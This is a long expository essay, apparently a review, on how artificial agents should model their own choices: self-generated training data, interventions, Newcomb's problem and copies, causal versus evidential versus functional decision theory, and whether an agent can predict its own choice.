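If we repeatedly retrain the model on its own winning games, the share that start with diamonds rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that this retraining converges on an optimal policy if the original players had some chance of taking every action in every state.

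Chat assistants already learn from their own outputs, for example when developers train them on human ratings of their answers, so this theory predicts they will be less prone to both errors. Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models, and later experiments address the question only indirectly. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that some language models keep repeating the action that appears most often in their record, even when it earns little. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek a choice between two equally good options. The models almost always started with the same one, and early wins made them more likely to stay with it, whereas people split their choices about evenly.

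Self-delusion would produce this behavior, but so would a habit of copying recent text or a reluctance to explore. A better experiment would show a model the same history twice, described once as its own picks and once as the picks of someone who knew the best arm. The model should treat the picks themselves as evidence only in the second case.

There is better evidence for the broader point that accurate prediction isn't enough for planning. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song, 2026) studied language-model agents made of several interacting components. World models that had learned only from observed sequences could predict those sequences accurately and still make unavoidable errors about interventions. Adding causal structure helped, most clearly when the agents used tools.

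### Which events are the agent's own

So far we have assumed that the agent can tell its own actions from other events. Ortega (2015) argues in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* that intervening is how a reasoner marks an event as its own. If the reasoner counts a lever's movement as its own doing, it cuts the movement off from earlier causes. Otherwise, it uses the movement as evidence about those causes. Ortega compares this to the immune system, which must continually maintain the boundary between the body and everything else.

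His example is an extraterrestrial who finds a barometer and doesn't know whether the weather controls it or it controls the weather. Low readings go with sunshine three times out of four (the reverse of a real barometer). If the extraterrestrial sees a low reading and then rain, each theory keeps its probability of 1/2, because both predict the same correlation. If it sets the barometer low and then sees rain, the probability that the weather controls the barometer rises to 2/3, because a barometer that controlled the weather would probably have brought sunshine.

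A visitor who wrongly thought it had caused a natural low reading would therefore reach 2/3 on evidence that favors neither theory. In the box game, the model made the opposite mistake and treated its own pick as someone else's.

Ortega does not say how a reasoner decides which events to mark as interventions. The reasoner can't work this out afterwards from its beliefs alone, because an event that is independent of its earlier causes may have been independent of them without any intervention. In a conversation, either party may produce any word, so Ortega and colleagues treat each word as two different symbols, depending on who produced it. With a vocabulary of two words, this gives 64 possible three-word histories instead of 8, and the model has to learn the right response to each.

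### Choices have causes

The main objection to this is that real choices have causes. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, points out that an intervention in the technical sense requires a cause of the action that is independent of its usual causes, and there may not be one. The corridor robot's turn depends entirely on its program and the camera image. It has no independent cause that could make it turn right, but it still has to decide. Even where an independent cause exists, it may be the wrong kind. Random electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles would qualify, but she shouldn't base a decision on what would follow if her arm twitched.

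Schwarz also shows that conditioning on an intervention can mislead an agent that is unsure of the chances. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under one, the intervention and some good outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and under the other, each has a chance of 0.1. The two events are independent under both hypotheses. But if the agent conditions on the intervention, the first hypothesis becomes 90% probable, and the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent would then have a reason to intervene for the sake of an outcome it can't affect.

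Schwarz is criticizing a 1994 proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, under which an agent conditions on the event of having intervened. The dispute grew out of Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice. The formula for P(o | do(a)) works differently because it is not a true conditional probability, as Stern notes in *The Chances of Choices*. It describes what would happen in a graph with some arrows missing, much as McCarthy and Hayes replaced an automaton's signals with typed ones, but nothing has to break those arrows in reality. The formula also leaves the agent's confidence in each hypothesis unchanged, so the probability of the good outcome stays at 0.5. That seems to be a sufficient answer for someone building a robot.

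Schwarz thinks we can do without interventions. He prefers a view from the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, on which the agent lists hypotheses about how outcomes depend on its actions, finds the expected value of each action under each hypothesis, and averages these values using its current credences in the hypotheses. In the box game the hypotheses are "prize in box 1" and "prize in box 2", so either pick is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

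He is right that this calculation does not refer to interventions. But it is the same sum as before, with hypotheses in place of hidden states, so at least in this game both sides recommend the same action and differ only in how they describe the choice. Under either description, the agent has to know what it cannot influence.

Stern defends Meek and Glymour's version. One reply on their behalf is that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if none of the other factors under consideration cause it. An agent may be confident that its choice isn't genuine, but it should still decide as if it were. To deal with unknown chances, Stern considers two further constraints on genuine choice:

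- Chance transparency: the agent is certain how likely it is to take each option.
- Chance indifference: every option is equally likely.

Either assumption removes the problem with unknown chances. All the hypotheses then give the intervention the same chance, so conditioning on the intervention favors none of them, and the probability of the good outcome in Schwarz's example stays at 0.5.

Deterministic machines fit these conditions badly. On a quiet day the corridor robot has a 100% chance of turning left, so under chance indifference it has no genuine choice. If it knows its own program, it meets chance transparency, but then turning right has probability zero, and conditioning on that action gives 0/0 again. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a short 2026 summary, Stern accepts that his constraints may be too demanding and suggests that this could begin an argument against causal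 decision theory, the view that agents should judge actions by what they cause. But such an argument would only affect versions of the theory that condition on interventions, and the formula with do(a) doesn't condition on them.

### When the agent has evidence about the outcome

Interventions run into a different problem when an agent already knows something about the results of its choice. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes a burglar who will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down the door if he needs to. A homeowner has a crystal ball that is never wrong, and it shows her front door broken tomorrow morning. If she kicks the door down herself, her chance of being burgled is 1 in 1,000. If she doesn't, the burglar is by far the most likely explanation for the broken door. Kicking it down therefore looks like protection against burglary, although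 it has no effect on which house the burglar picks.

Treating the kick as an intervention doesn't help. The kick and the burglar are both possible causes of the broken door, so once she knows that the door will break, evidence for one cause is evidence against the other.

Stern proposes treating the evidence as an intervention too. While deciding, the homeowner should suppose that something unconnected with her or the burglar will break the door. Her chance of being burgled is then 1 in 1,000 whatever she does, so she has no reason to hurt her foot. She needn't believe this, and if she leaves the door alone she should still expect a burglar. Stern justifies the method by requiring that a deliberating agent treat its choice as irrelevant to anything it already takes as settled, an idea he traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He doesn't say whether leaving the door alone is the right decision,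 and the case for kicking it is not obviously unreasonable.

The method is easier to accept in an ordinary case. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and a gene can also blacken them while protecting against cancer. A smoker learns from a test that her lungs are already black, but the published statistical model has a variable only for their future state. Her lungs will be black whatever she does now, so treating their future state as an intervention describes her situation correctly. If she conditioned on black lungs instead, not smoking would make the protective gene more likely, which would wrongly look like a reason to quit.

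### Cause and effect from the agent's point of view

The do-operator takes the direction of the arrows as given. That direction is hard to find in fundamental physics, whose dynamical laws work the same way forwards and backwards in time. Causal perspectivalism is the view that the direction of causation reflects the standpoint of agents. The philosopher Huw Price defends this view. He holds roughly that B is an effect of A if, from an agent's perspective, controlling A is a means of controlling B.

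*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) describes a simple machine that could have such a perspective. The machine fires particles toward a small hill at one of two energies. Fast particles clear the hill and never return, while slow ones roll back. At first the machine fires both kinds equally often. It keeps two lists in memory, recording a 1 in the first whenever it fires a slow particle and a 1 in the second whenever a particle comes back. Apart from errors, the two lists match. A learning mechanism rewards returns, so the machine comes to fire almost only slow particles.

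An observer who can't see the lists can describe all this using thermodynamics alone, without mentioning causes. An external power supply drives the machine into a more ordered state, and an absorber beyond the hill warms up more slowly. Inside the machine, however, firing a slow particle is a way to get one back. For Milburn and Shrapnel, the causal relation is what the learning mechanism has stored about the two lists.

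In Milburn and Shrapnel's machine, actuators do work on the world and the world does work on sensors, so cause and effect are not interchangeable. Reversing time in their equations swaps the actuators and sensors. This suggests a partial answer to Ortega's question about which events an agent should mark as its own. A robot could mark whatever its actuators do. This would help a language model less, because it receives its own earlier words and the user's words through the same input.

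The hill turned back slow particles before the machine had learned anything, and would do so even if the machine had no memory, so the model doesn't show that causation exists only for agents. Price pointed out another limitation to Milburn and Shrapnel. Their machine can pick its actions at random while it learns, and it assigns no probability to what it will do next, so they consider the model too simple to account for volition.

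## Whether control extends to predictors and copies

Suppose an engineer installs the corridor robot's program in a second robot, and also runs the program overnight to forecast the first robot's turns for the next day. The first robot's motors don't move the second robot or change the forecast. But given the same inputs, both robots and the forecast will agree, and the first robot may know that. When it considers turning right, it can treat the other robot and the forecast as fixed, as it treats the cart, or assume they change along with its own turn. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent with a copy might think it controls both bodies or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

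### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

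Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work through the problem in several ways. If the agent conditions on its choice, it gets

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If it holds the prediction fixed, with probability p that the opaque box is full, it gets

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is now better by $1,000, whatever p is. The two methods would disagree even with a much less accurate predictor, since by the same arithmetic conditioning favors taking one box whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

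Agents who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000. Defenders of taking both reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reached that decision.

### The exact copy

The same conflict arises without a predictor. Two agents sit in separate rooms, knowing that they reason in exactly the same way, and each must cooperate or defect. One agent's winnings are:

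| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same four amounts as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Defecting adds $1,000 whatever the copy does. But exact copies with the same inputs always make the same choice, so the agent can receive only $1,000,000 or $1,000.

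McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" implies that the agent can't make its copy cooperate. If we replace one agent's output signal with our own, the other's output doesn't change. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the agent does control its copy's output, because it controls what its algorithm outputs and the copy runs the same algorithm. A causal theorist can reply that the agent controls only one run of the algorithm.

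### Three notions of influence

These answers rest on different notions of influence, each with a decision theory named after it. They differ in what the agent changes in its model when it considers an option:

| Influence | What the agent varies | What changes with it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its physical action, as in do(a) | Effects of the action | Earlier predictions, the copy's action and anything else the action doesn't cause |
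| Evidential | The fact that it acts this way | Everything the action is evidence about | What the agent has already observed |
| Functional | The output of its decision procedure for this input | The actions of copies, accurate predictions, and the effects of both | Correlations that don't depend on this output |

Yudkowsky and Soares explain functional influence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. If both happen to be pink, their colors are not linked in this way. Like an evidential agent, a functional agent takes one box and cooperates with its copy.

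Functional and evidential agents respond differently to a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer knows whether the rumor is true and can predict her perfectly. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay.

Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that her house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. But neither paying nor a policy of paying changes whether she has termites. The policy only affects whether she gets the letter. If the probability of termites is t, people who would pay lose an average of t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, and people who would refuse lose an average of t × $1,000,000. Causal and functional agents both refuse.

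### Betting on the past

If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature fix every choice, much as a perfect predictor would foresee it. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes two bets that the philosopher Arif Ahmed based on this idea.

In the bet on the past, H is a proposition about the state of the world long ago. The agent is nearly certain that a set of deterministic laws, L, is true. It also knows that L determines that it takes Bet 1 if H is true and Bet 2 if H is false.

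| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet 2 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

An agent that takes Bet 1 will almost certainly win $1, and one that takes Bet 2 will almost certainly lose $1, so an evidential agent takes Bet 1. A causal agent holds H fixed and finds Bet 2 better by $9 in both columns, so it takes Bet 2 even though it expects to lose.

It is unclear what a functional agent should do. The ancient world did not run the agent's program, which is a reason to hold H fixed. But H settles what the program will output, as an accurate prediction would. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory needs a rule for such cases, and they don't supply one.

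Causal theorists disagree about Bet 2. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2022) thinks the argument for it is as good as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. McNamara finds Bet 2 absurd. He argues that what we hold fixed in "if I had chosen otherwise" depends on which questions matter in the context. If the question is whether L is true, we hold L fixed. A different choice would then have required a different past, which favors Bet 1.

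Ahmed's other case is a bet of $1 for or against L. The agent should bet on L, since it is nearly certain of L and can't affect it. But on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if the agent had chosen differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the choice, when a small violation of the laws would have occurred. An agent that bets on L and wins would therefore also have won by betting against it. A causal agent that accepts this account may bet against a law it is nearly sure of.

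Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, argues that the trouble arises because the agent can't affect the past or the laws, but together they entail its choice, so it can't consistently hold both fixed while varying the choice. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers an account on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, suggest adding impossible worlds to the standard account. Elga argues that a wide range of decision theories can't recommend the sensible bet on the laws while also recommending taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

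A program that uses do(a) can do both if its graph has separate nodes for the past, the laws and the choice. Cutting the arrows into the choice leaves the past and the laws unchanged. The program then bets on L, takes both boxes, and also takes Bet 2. But its model gives some probability to a logically impossible combination of past, laws and choice. That seems tolerable if the program uses the model to compare options but not to forecast what will happen.

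### News from the future

Stern's homeowner with the crystal ball had a belief about the future that the future events themselves caused. Gallow calls this foreknowledge in *Decision and foreknowledge*, and argues that the problems it seems to create for causal decision theory are ones the theory already faced.

In one of his cases, Santa has wrapped a toy for one child and coal for her sister. The child has a decorative sticker, and a reliable oracle tells her that whichever gift she puts it on will turn out to contain the toy. An evidential agent puts the sticker on her own gift. A causal agent doesn't care where it goes, and a functional agent presumably doesn't either, because what Santa packed doesn't depend on her decision procedure any more than the termites did.

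Gallow suggests imagining a friend who has looked inside the gifts. Whatever he saw, the friend would think it foolish to pay $90 for the right to place the sticker. The child controls what she should believe about the toy, but not who gets it.

Another case reverses this. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He will survive with probability 90% if he spends his life savings on armor, and 10% if he doesn't. The oracle says that he will survive. Gallow values survival at 10 and the savings at 1. The three kinds of agent now do three different things:

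- An evidential agent takes survival as given, compares 11 with 10, and keeps the savings.
- A causal agent gets 9 + c for buying and 11 − 9c for not buying, where c is its probability that it will buy. It should buy if c is above 1/5 and keep its money if c is below 1/5.
- A functional agent probably buys. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss oracles, but they allow an agent's observations to depend on what it would do after making them. Agents who would buy survive 90% of the time, for an average value of 9. Agents who wouldn't buy average 2.

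The causal agent's calculations depend on what the oracle foresaw. If the pauper is going to buy armor, the oracle foresaw him surviving in armor, and without it he would have had only a 10% chance of surviving. The oracle didn't tell him that he would survive whatever he did. He controls whether he survives, even though he will believe that he survives whether or not he buys the armor. Gallow thinks it is a defect that the advice changes with the agent's forecast of what it will do, but the same defect appears in cases without an oracle.

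He also has a strong objection to Stern's method of holding foreknown facts fixed. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle says that it will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If the agent holds that fixed while it considers taking the $1, it concludes that it would still end up $100 richer, so the method permits it to take the $1.

### Which computations are the same

Functional influence requires a fact about which physical systems share the agent's computation. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that such a fact exists. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and no sign wherever ours would show a minus. The hardware doesn't determine whether it computes the same sums as ours or their negatives. If the minus sign means the same there as here, it computes the negative of each sum. If people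 there read unsigned numbers as negative, it computes the same sums as ours.

This example is less damaging than it looks, because on either reading, anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, and that may be all a functional agent needs. A predictor who swapped the labels in her notes but still filled the boxes correctly would predict just as well. MacAskill's wider worry is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms, depending on how we map its states. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's program under one mapping, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

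The problem is more practical for near copies. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing the algorithm of Claude Opus 4.6 would change that of Claude Opus 4.7. Engineers could measure how often the two models choose alike, but they couldn't tell from that how much of the agreement comes from a shared computation, as with the calculators' answers, and how much has some other cause, as with their color.

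MacAskill adds that many predictors don't model the agent's reasoning at all. If Scottish people tended to take one box and English people tended to take both, a predictor could beat chance by knowing only the agent's nationality. A functional agent would treat this as only a correlation and take both boxes. But we can imagine a gradual series of cases from this predictor to one who simulates the agent, and somewhere in that series the functional agent must suddenly switch to taking one box.

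Any agent that compares expected values changes its choice abruptly when one option overtakes another, so a sudden switch is not in itself a defect. With Newcomb's prizes, a functional agent should switch once its output changes the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. The problem is instead that nobody has said how to measure that change in the intermediate cases.

### What would have been different

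If a program outputs "one box" for a certain input, that is a mathematical fact. Supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and it is hard to say what else would then be different. MacAskill suspects that a world where arithmetic failed would have no atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of such suppositions the main drawback of their view compared with causal decision theory. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, which are also necessarily true or necessarily false. This reply helps only an agent that doesn't yet know its own output.

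Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition: "I am the kind of agent who takes one box." This could be true without any change to arithmetic. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, similarly distinguishes a particular mathematical function from "my algorithm, whichever it is". If the agent had used a different algorithm, a predictor who examined it would have made a different prediction. This seems to be the best answer for people, who rarely know what algorithm they use.

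This approach may not work for an artificial agent that can read its own source code and is certain which function it runs. Spurious proofs about the options it rejects can also mislead such an agent. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even for these agents. One possible solution is to treat an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what the agent's terms mean. Another is to train agents to find the dependency graphs that work best in typical situations.

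MacAskill's most forceful objection applies even if we can say which computations are the same and what would have been different. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in 10²⁴ simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying she had predicted that it would take the right box.

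An agent following functional decision theory takes the left box, because if its program had output "left", the simulation would have done so too, and there would be no bomb. This is a reasonable policy to choose in advance, but the agent is choosing after it has seen the bomb. Across all cases, agents who would go left burn once in 10²⁴ times, while the others almost always pay $100, so going left is the better policy unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶.

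Some functional theorists reply that the agent can't know whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that a conscious person knows she isn't an unconscious simulation. That objection may not apply to a program, since its simulated and real runs can receive identical inputs. However, the functional theorists' reply relies on ordinary causation, in which the simulated choice affects the contents of the box, so it doesn't support a separate logical kind of control. The policy calculation gives a designer a good reason to build an agent that goes left, but it is a much weaker reason to think that the agent, holding the note, controls whether the bomb is there.

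### What a copied or inspected agent has to represent

The researcher Jessica Taylor recommends that an agent's model distinguish "my action" from "the action of the computer embodying me", and interventions on one from interventions on the other. Suppose two corridor robots with the same program reach a junction together, and each can cut in or give way. Cutting in saves a robot 10 seconds and delays the other by 30. If we intervene on one computer's action, the other robot behaves as before, and cutting in saves 10 seconds. If "my action" means the decision that both computers carry out, intervening on it changes what both robots do, and cutting in delays each by a net 20 seconds.

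A causal agent has to represent only the effects of its own computer's output, a forecast of what its copy will do, and when anyone will inspect the agent's code. By changing its code before a predictor reads it, the agent can cause a different prediction in the ordinary causal sense. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would willingly bind itself to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction. An agent that doesn't keep track of who will read its code and when will miss this effect.

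An evidential agent has to represent how likely its copies and predictors are to match each of its options, and it must not give any option probability zero. At the junction, it should give way if the other robot matches its choice more than two-thirds of the time. It doesn't need to know why the choices match, which makes its model simpler but makes it vulnerable to the termite letter.

A functional agent needs a map of where else its computation runs, on what inputs, and how accurately inspectors model it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider learning such a map from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Part of this is easier for software, because deployment records can show which machines loaded the same file. But the records don't show whether two machines' cameras saw the same thing, or whether random numbers in the program made their runs diverge.

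The engineer who writes the program for both robots can avoid the dispute. Her choice causes both robots' behavior, so on all three views she should program them to give way.

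## Whether an agent can and should predict its own choice

To compare its options, a causal agent in the pauper's position needs c, the probability it gives to buying the armor. This is an option credence, the probability that a deliberating agent gives to taking one of its options. Some writers argue that no agent can predict itself completely, and others argue that even an agent that could predict itself should have no option credences while it is still deciding. These claims need separate arguments, because an agent might easily predict its own choice and still have no use for the prediction.

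### A box that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Anyone who predicts which light will flash has to enter the prediction into the box, which then flashes the other light. Nothing in the box is random. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, writes the same device as a short program. The program asks the user whether it will choose "true" or "false" and then prints the opposite of the user's answer. Even a user who has read the whole program can't enter a correct prediction.

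In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reduce the problem to one equation. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The prediction is correct if P = A, but the box always does the opposite of what is predicted, so A = not-P. A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which has no solution, however much the predictor knows and however fast it calculates.

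The predictor may still know what the box will choose, as long as it doesn't show the box its prediction. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. It can work out that it will print 0 and that the box will therefore choose 1. But it can't print 1, because the box would then choose 0.

An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, can respond to a prediction of its choice by one of four fixed rules: always do 0, always do 1, comply with the prediction, or defy it. Only defiance makes every prediction false. With more actions, the share of rules that falsify every prediction grows, but it stays below 37%. This is a reason to doubt Rummens and Cuypers' view that correct predictions are generally impossible once the action depends on the prediction.

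Predictions can also be probabilities. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who performs an act only if he is told that its probability is below 50%. Any probability Bob hears is therefore badly wrong. But if he responded to a forecast of p by acting with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would be exactly right. Every forecast fails in the original case only because Bob's behavior jumps at 50%. If his chance of acting changed smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast would always be correct.

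### What no general predictor can do

The box defeats only predictions that someone shows it. A program that can run the predictor for itself doesn't need anyone to show it anything. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, give a short version of the argument, which follows Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell whether every other program will eventually stop:

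1. Suppose a program called Predict takes any agent's program listing and an input, and always reports in finite time whether the agent will choose 0 or 1.
2. Write an agent called Rebel. It takes a listing, asks Predict what the agent with that listing will do when it receives its own listing as input, and chooses the opposite.
3. Give Rebel its own listing. If Predict reports that Rebel will choose 0, Rebel chooses 1. If Predict reports 1, Rebel chooses 0.

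Predict must therefore be wrong about Rebel or never finish, so no program can do what step 1 supposes.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this kind of argument to "deciders", systems that answer yes-or-no questions with no time limit. He shows that no general method can predict, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will answer and what it will answer. The limit remains even if the method is allowed occasional mistakes, because any given method will still fail some of the time.

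Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit T, which depends on the length of the decider's description and of the question. If a decider hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as no. A predictor can now work out the answer by running the decider for T steps, but Lloyd proves that no general predictor can always finish within T steps.

A table could have a numbered row for every decider and a numbered column for every question, with each cell holding that decider's answer to that question. If a general predictor could fill in any cell within the time limit, we could build a decider, g, that receives a number k, uses the predictor to find the answer in row k, column k, and gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g would also finish within the limit and have its own row. But then g's answer in row g, column g would have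 to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

Lloyd concludes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance has to work at least as hard as the decider. His theorem doesn't support that for every decision. It shows that a method that works for all deciders must sometimes be slow, but a particular decider may be easy to predict. An engineer who knows the corridor robot's policy doesn't have to simulate the comparison of travel times, because she only needs to see whether there is a cart. If a program calculates for an hour and then says yes whatever it has found, anyone who has noticed this can predict its answer immediately. Lloyd also measures time in computational steps, so a predictor on a faster computer might finish first even if it simulates everything. (Computational sourcehood, an account of free will, concerns decisions that nobody can predict by such shortcuts.)

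Ismael thinks that limits on computation are irrelevant, because a person who could simulate her own decision instantly could still look at the result and do the opposite. This is true, but Lloyd's proof also relies on a decider that does the opposite of what is predicted, so the two arguments are more similar than Ismael suggests. Lloyd's proof also applies to predictions that nobody reveals.

A machine that tried to predict everything about itself would also have a problem with memory. Syrakos imagines a computer that simulates its own memory at twice the speed of real time. After t seconds, its memory represents its state at 2t seconds, which represents its state at 4t seconds, and so on, so a finite memory would contain an infinite future. Any state of an isolated deterministic machine already fixes all its later states, so this is less absurd than it sounds. His more convincing point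 is that a computer that needs its whole memory to represent itself has none left for any other task. But an agent seldom needs such a complete forecast. The corridor robot, for example, can store a prediction of its next turn in one bit.

### What the box shows about determinism

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces acting on it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. If determinism is true, this intelligence should be able to predict what Ismael's box will do. But if it has to enter its prediction into the box, the prediction will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and they disagree about what it shows.

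Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an observer outside the universe from a predictor inside it. The past and the laws of nature fix both the prediction that the inside predictor prints and the action that follows, and they may fix them so that the two differ. An outside observer's forecast is separate from both, so it can always match the action. On this view, determinism guarantees that events are predictable from outside the universe but not from within it.

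Ismael adds that determinism doesn't give an inside predictor the information it would need. Newton's laws allow for one more object whose pull would change the outcome, however many past events the predictor has recorded. It would have to know that its record was complete, which no amount of observation can establish. In special relativity, influences that couldn't have reached the predictor by the time it made its prediction may still arrive in time to affect the event.

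Syrakos denies that the paradox reveals anything about determinism. In one of his examples, someone must predict whether an empty square on a sheet of paper will be filled or empty in a few seconds. She must answer "empty" by filling it in and "filled" by leaving it blank. The paper and pencil will behave exactly as physics predicts, and she will get it wrong only because the rules make a correct answer impossible.

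Ismael's point is a good objection to Laplace's intelligence, but we don't need it to explain the box, since the user of Syrakos's program has all the relevant information and still fails. Syrakos accepts most of Rummens and Cuypers's explanation of the box. Neither side takes the paradox as proof of free will. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a simple machine can do the opposite of what was predicted, and that a man who helps his neighbor fix a shed may do so freely even if someone predicted it.

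An agent that predicts its own choice is in the same position as the box if its decision routine can read the forecast, but it need not act against the forecast. If the corridor robot reads the forecast "left" and compares the travel times as usual, it will turn left and the forecast will be correct.

### A bet on one's own act

Even if an agent could predict its own choice, perhaps it shouldn't do so while deliberating. Levi (2007) defends the best-known version of this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent doesn't assign any of its options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that it doesn't assign them probabilities at all. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn both defend the strong thesis with arguments about betting.

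Suppose a bet pays $100 if it rains, and Ana is equally willing to buy or sell it for $45. Her betting rate for rain is then 0.45, which many theorists treat as her credence that it will rain.

Now suppose Ana is deciding whether to go to a concert, which is worth $10 to her, or stay at home, which is worth $6. Someone offers her a bet that costs C dollars and pays $5 if she goes. She has four options:

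| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the concert | $15 − C | $10 |
| Stays at home | $6 − C | $6 |

At any price below $5, her best option is to take the bet and go, and at exactly $5 she loses nothing by doing so. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $5 for a bet that pays $5, so her betting rate for going is 1.

Levi's argument takes five steps:

1. Ana's credence in a statement equals her betting rate for it.
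2. While she deliberates, both the bet and the concert are up to her, so she chooses among all four combinations.
3. Her betting rate for the better act is 1, so by step 1 she is certain that she will go to the concert.
4. If she is certain that she won't stay at home, staying at home is not an option for her.
5. Her only option is then the best one. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so a theory of rational choice would never have any options to reject.

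Levi finds that result unacceptable, and avoids it by denying that Ana should have a credence about which option she will take.

A bet on staying at home illustrates Spohn's argument. Ana values going to the concert $4 more than staying at home, so she will take the bet and stay if her net gain from it is more than $4. She accepts a bet that costs $10 and pays $15, but refuses one that costs $4 and pays $6, although the price is two-thirds of the payout in both. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the odds, so she has no betting rate for staying at home.

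Rabinowicz objects that being willing to take the bet and go is different from being willing to take the bet. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Levi replies that Ana controls the combination, so she has no such doubt. That seems right given Levi's description of the choice.

Rabinowicz has a better reply. He rejects step 1. He grants that bets can't measure Ana's credence that she will go, because offering her a bet changes how likely she is to go. But this is a problem with the measurement, and it doesn't show that she has no credence.

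He also describes a bet that wouldn't interfere. Ana agrees on a price for a bet that pays $10 if she goes to the concert, and the other party then decides whether she must buy it or sell it. She has no idea which it will be, so the agreement gives her no reason to go or to stay. If her credence that she will go is 0.7, the only price that protects her from an expected loss either way is $7. At $6 she would expect to lose $1 if she had to sell, and at $8 she would expect to lose $1 if she had to buy. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party will do.

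In his response, Levi accepts that his argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, and that an agent could have option credences without being incoherent. But he maintains that they would be useless to a deliberating agent, because she couldn't use them to calculate the value of anything. The betting argument therefore doesn't settle whether option credences are possible, and the remaining question is what use they have.

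### Beliefs that make themselves true

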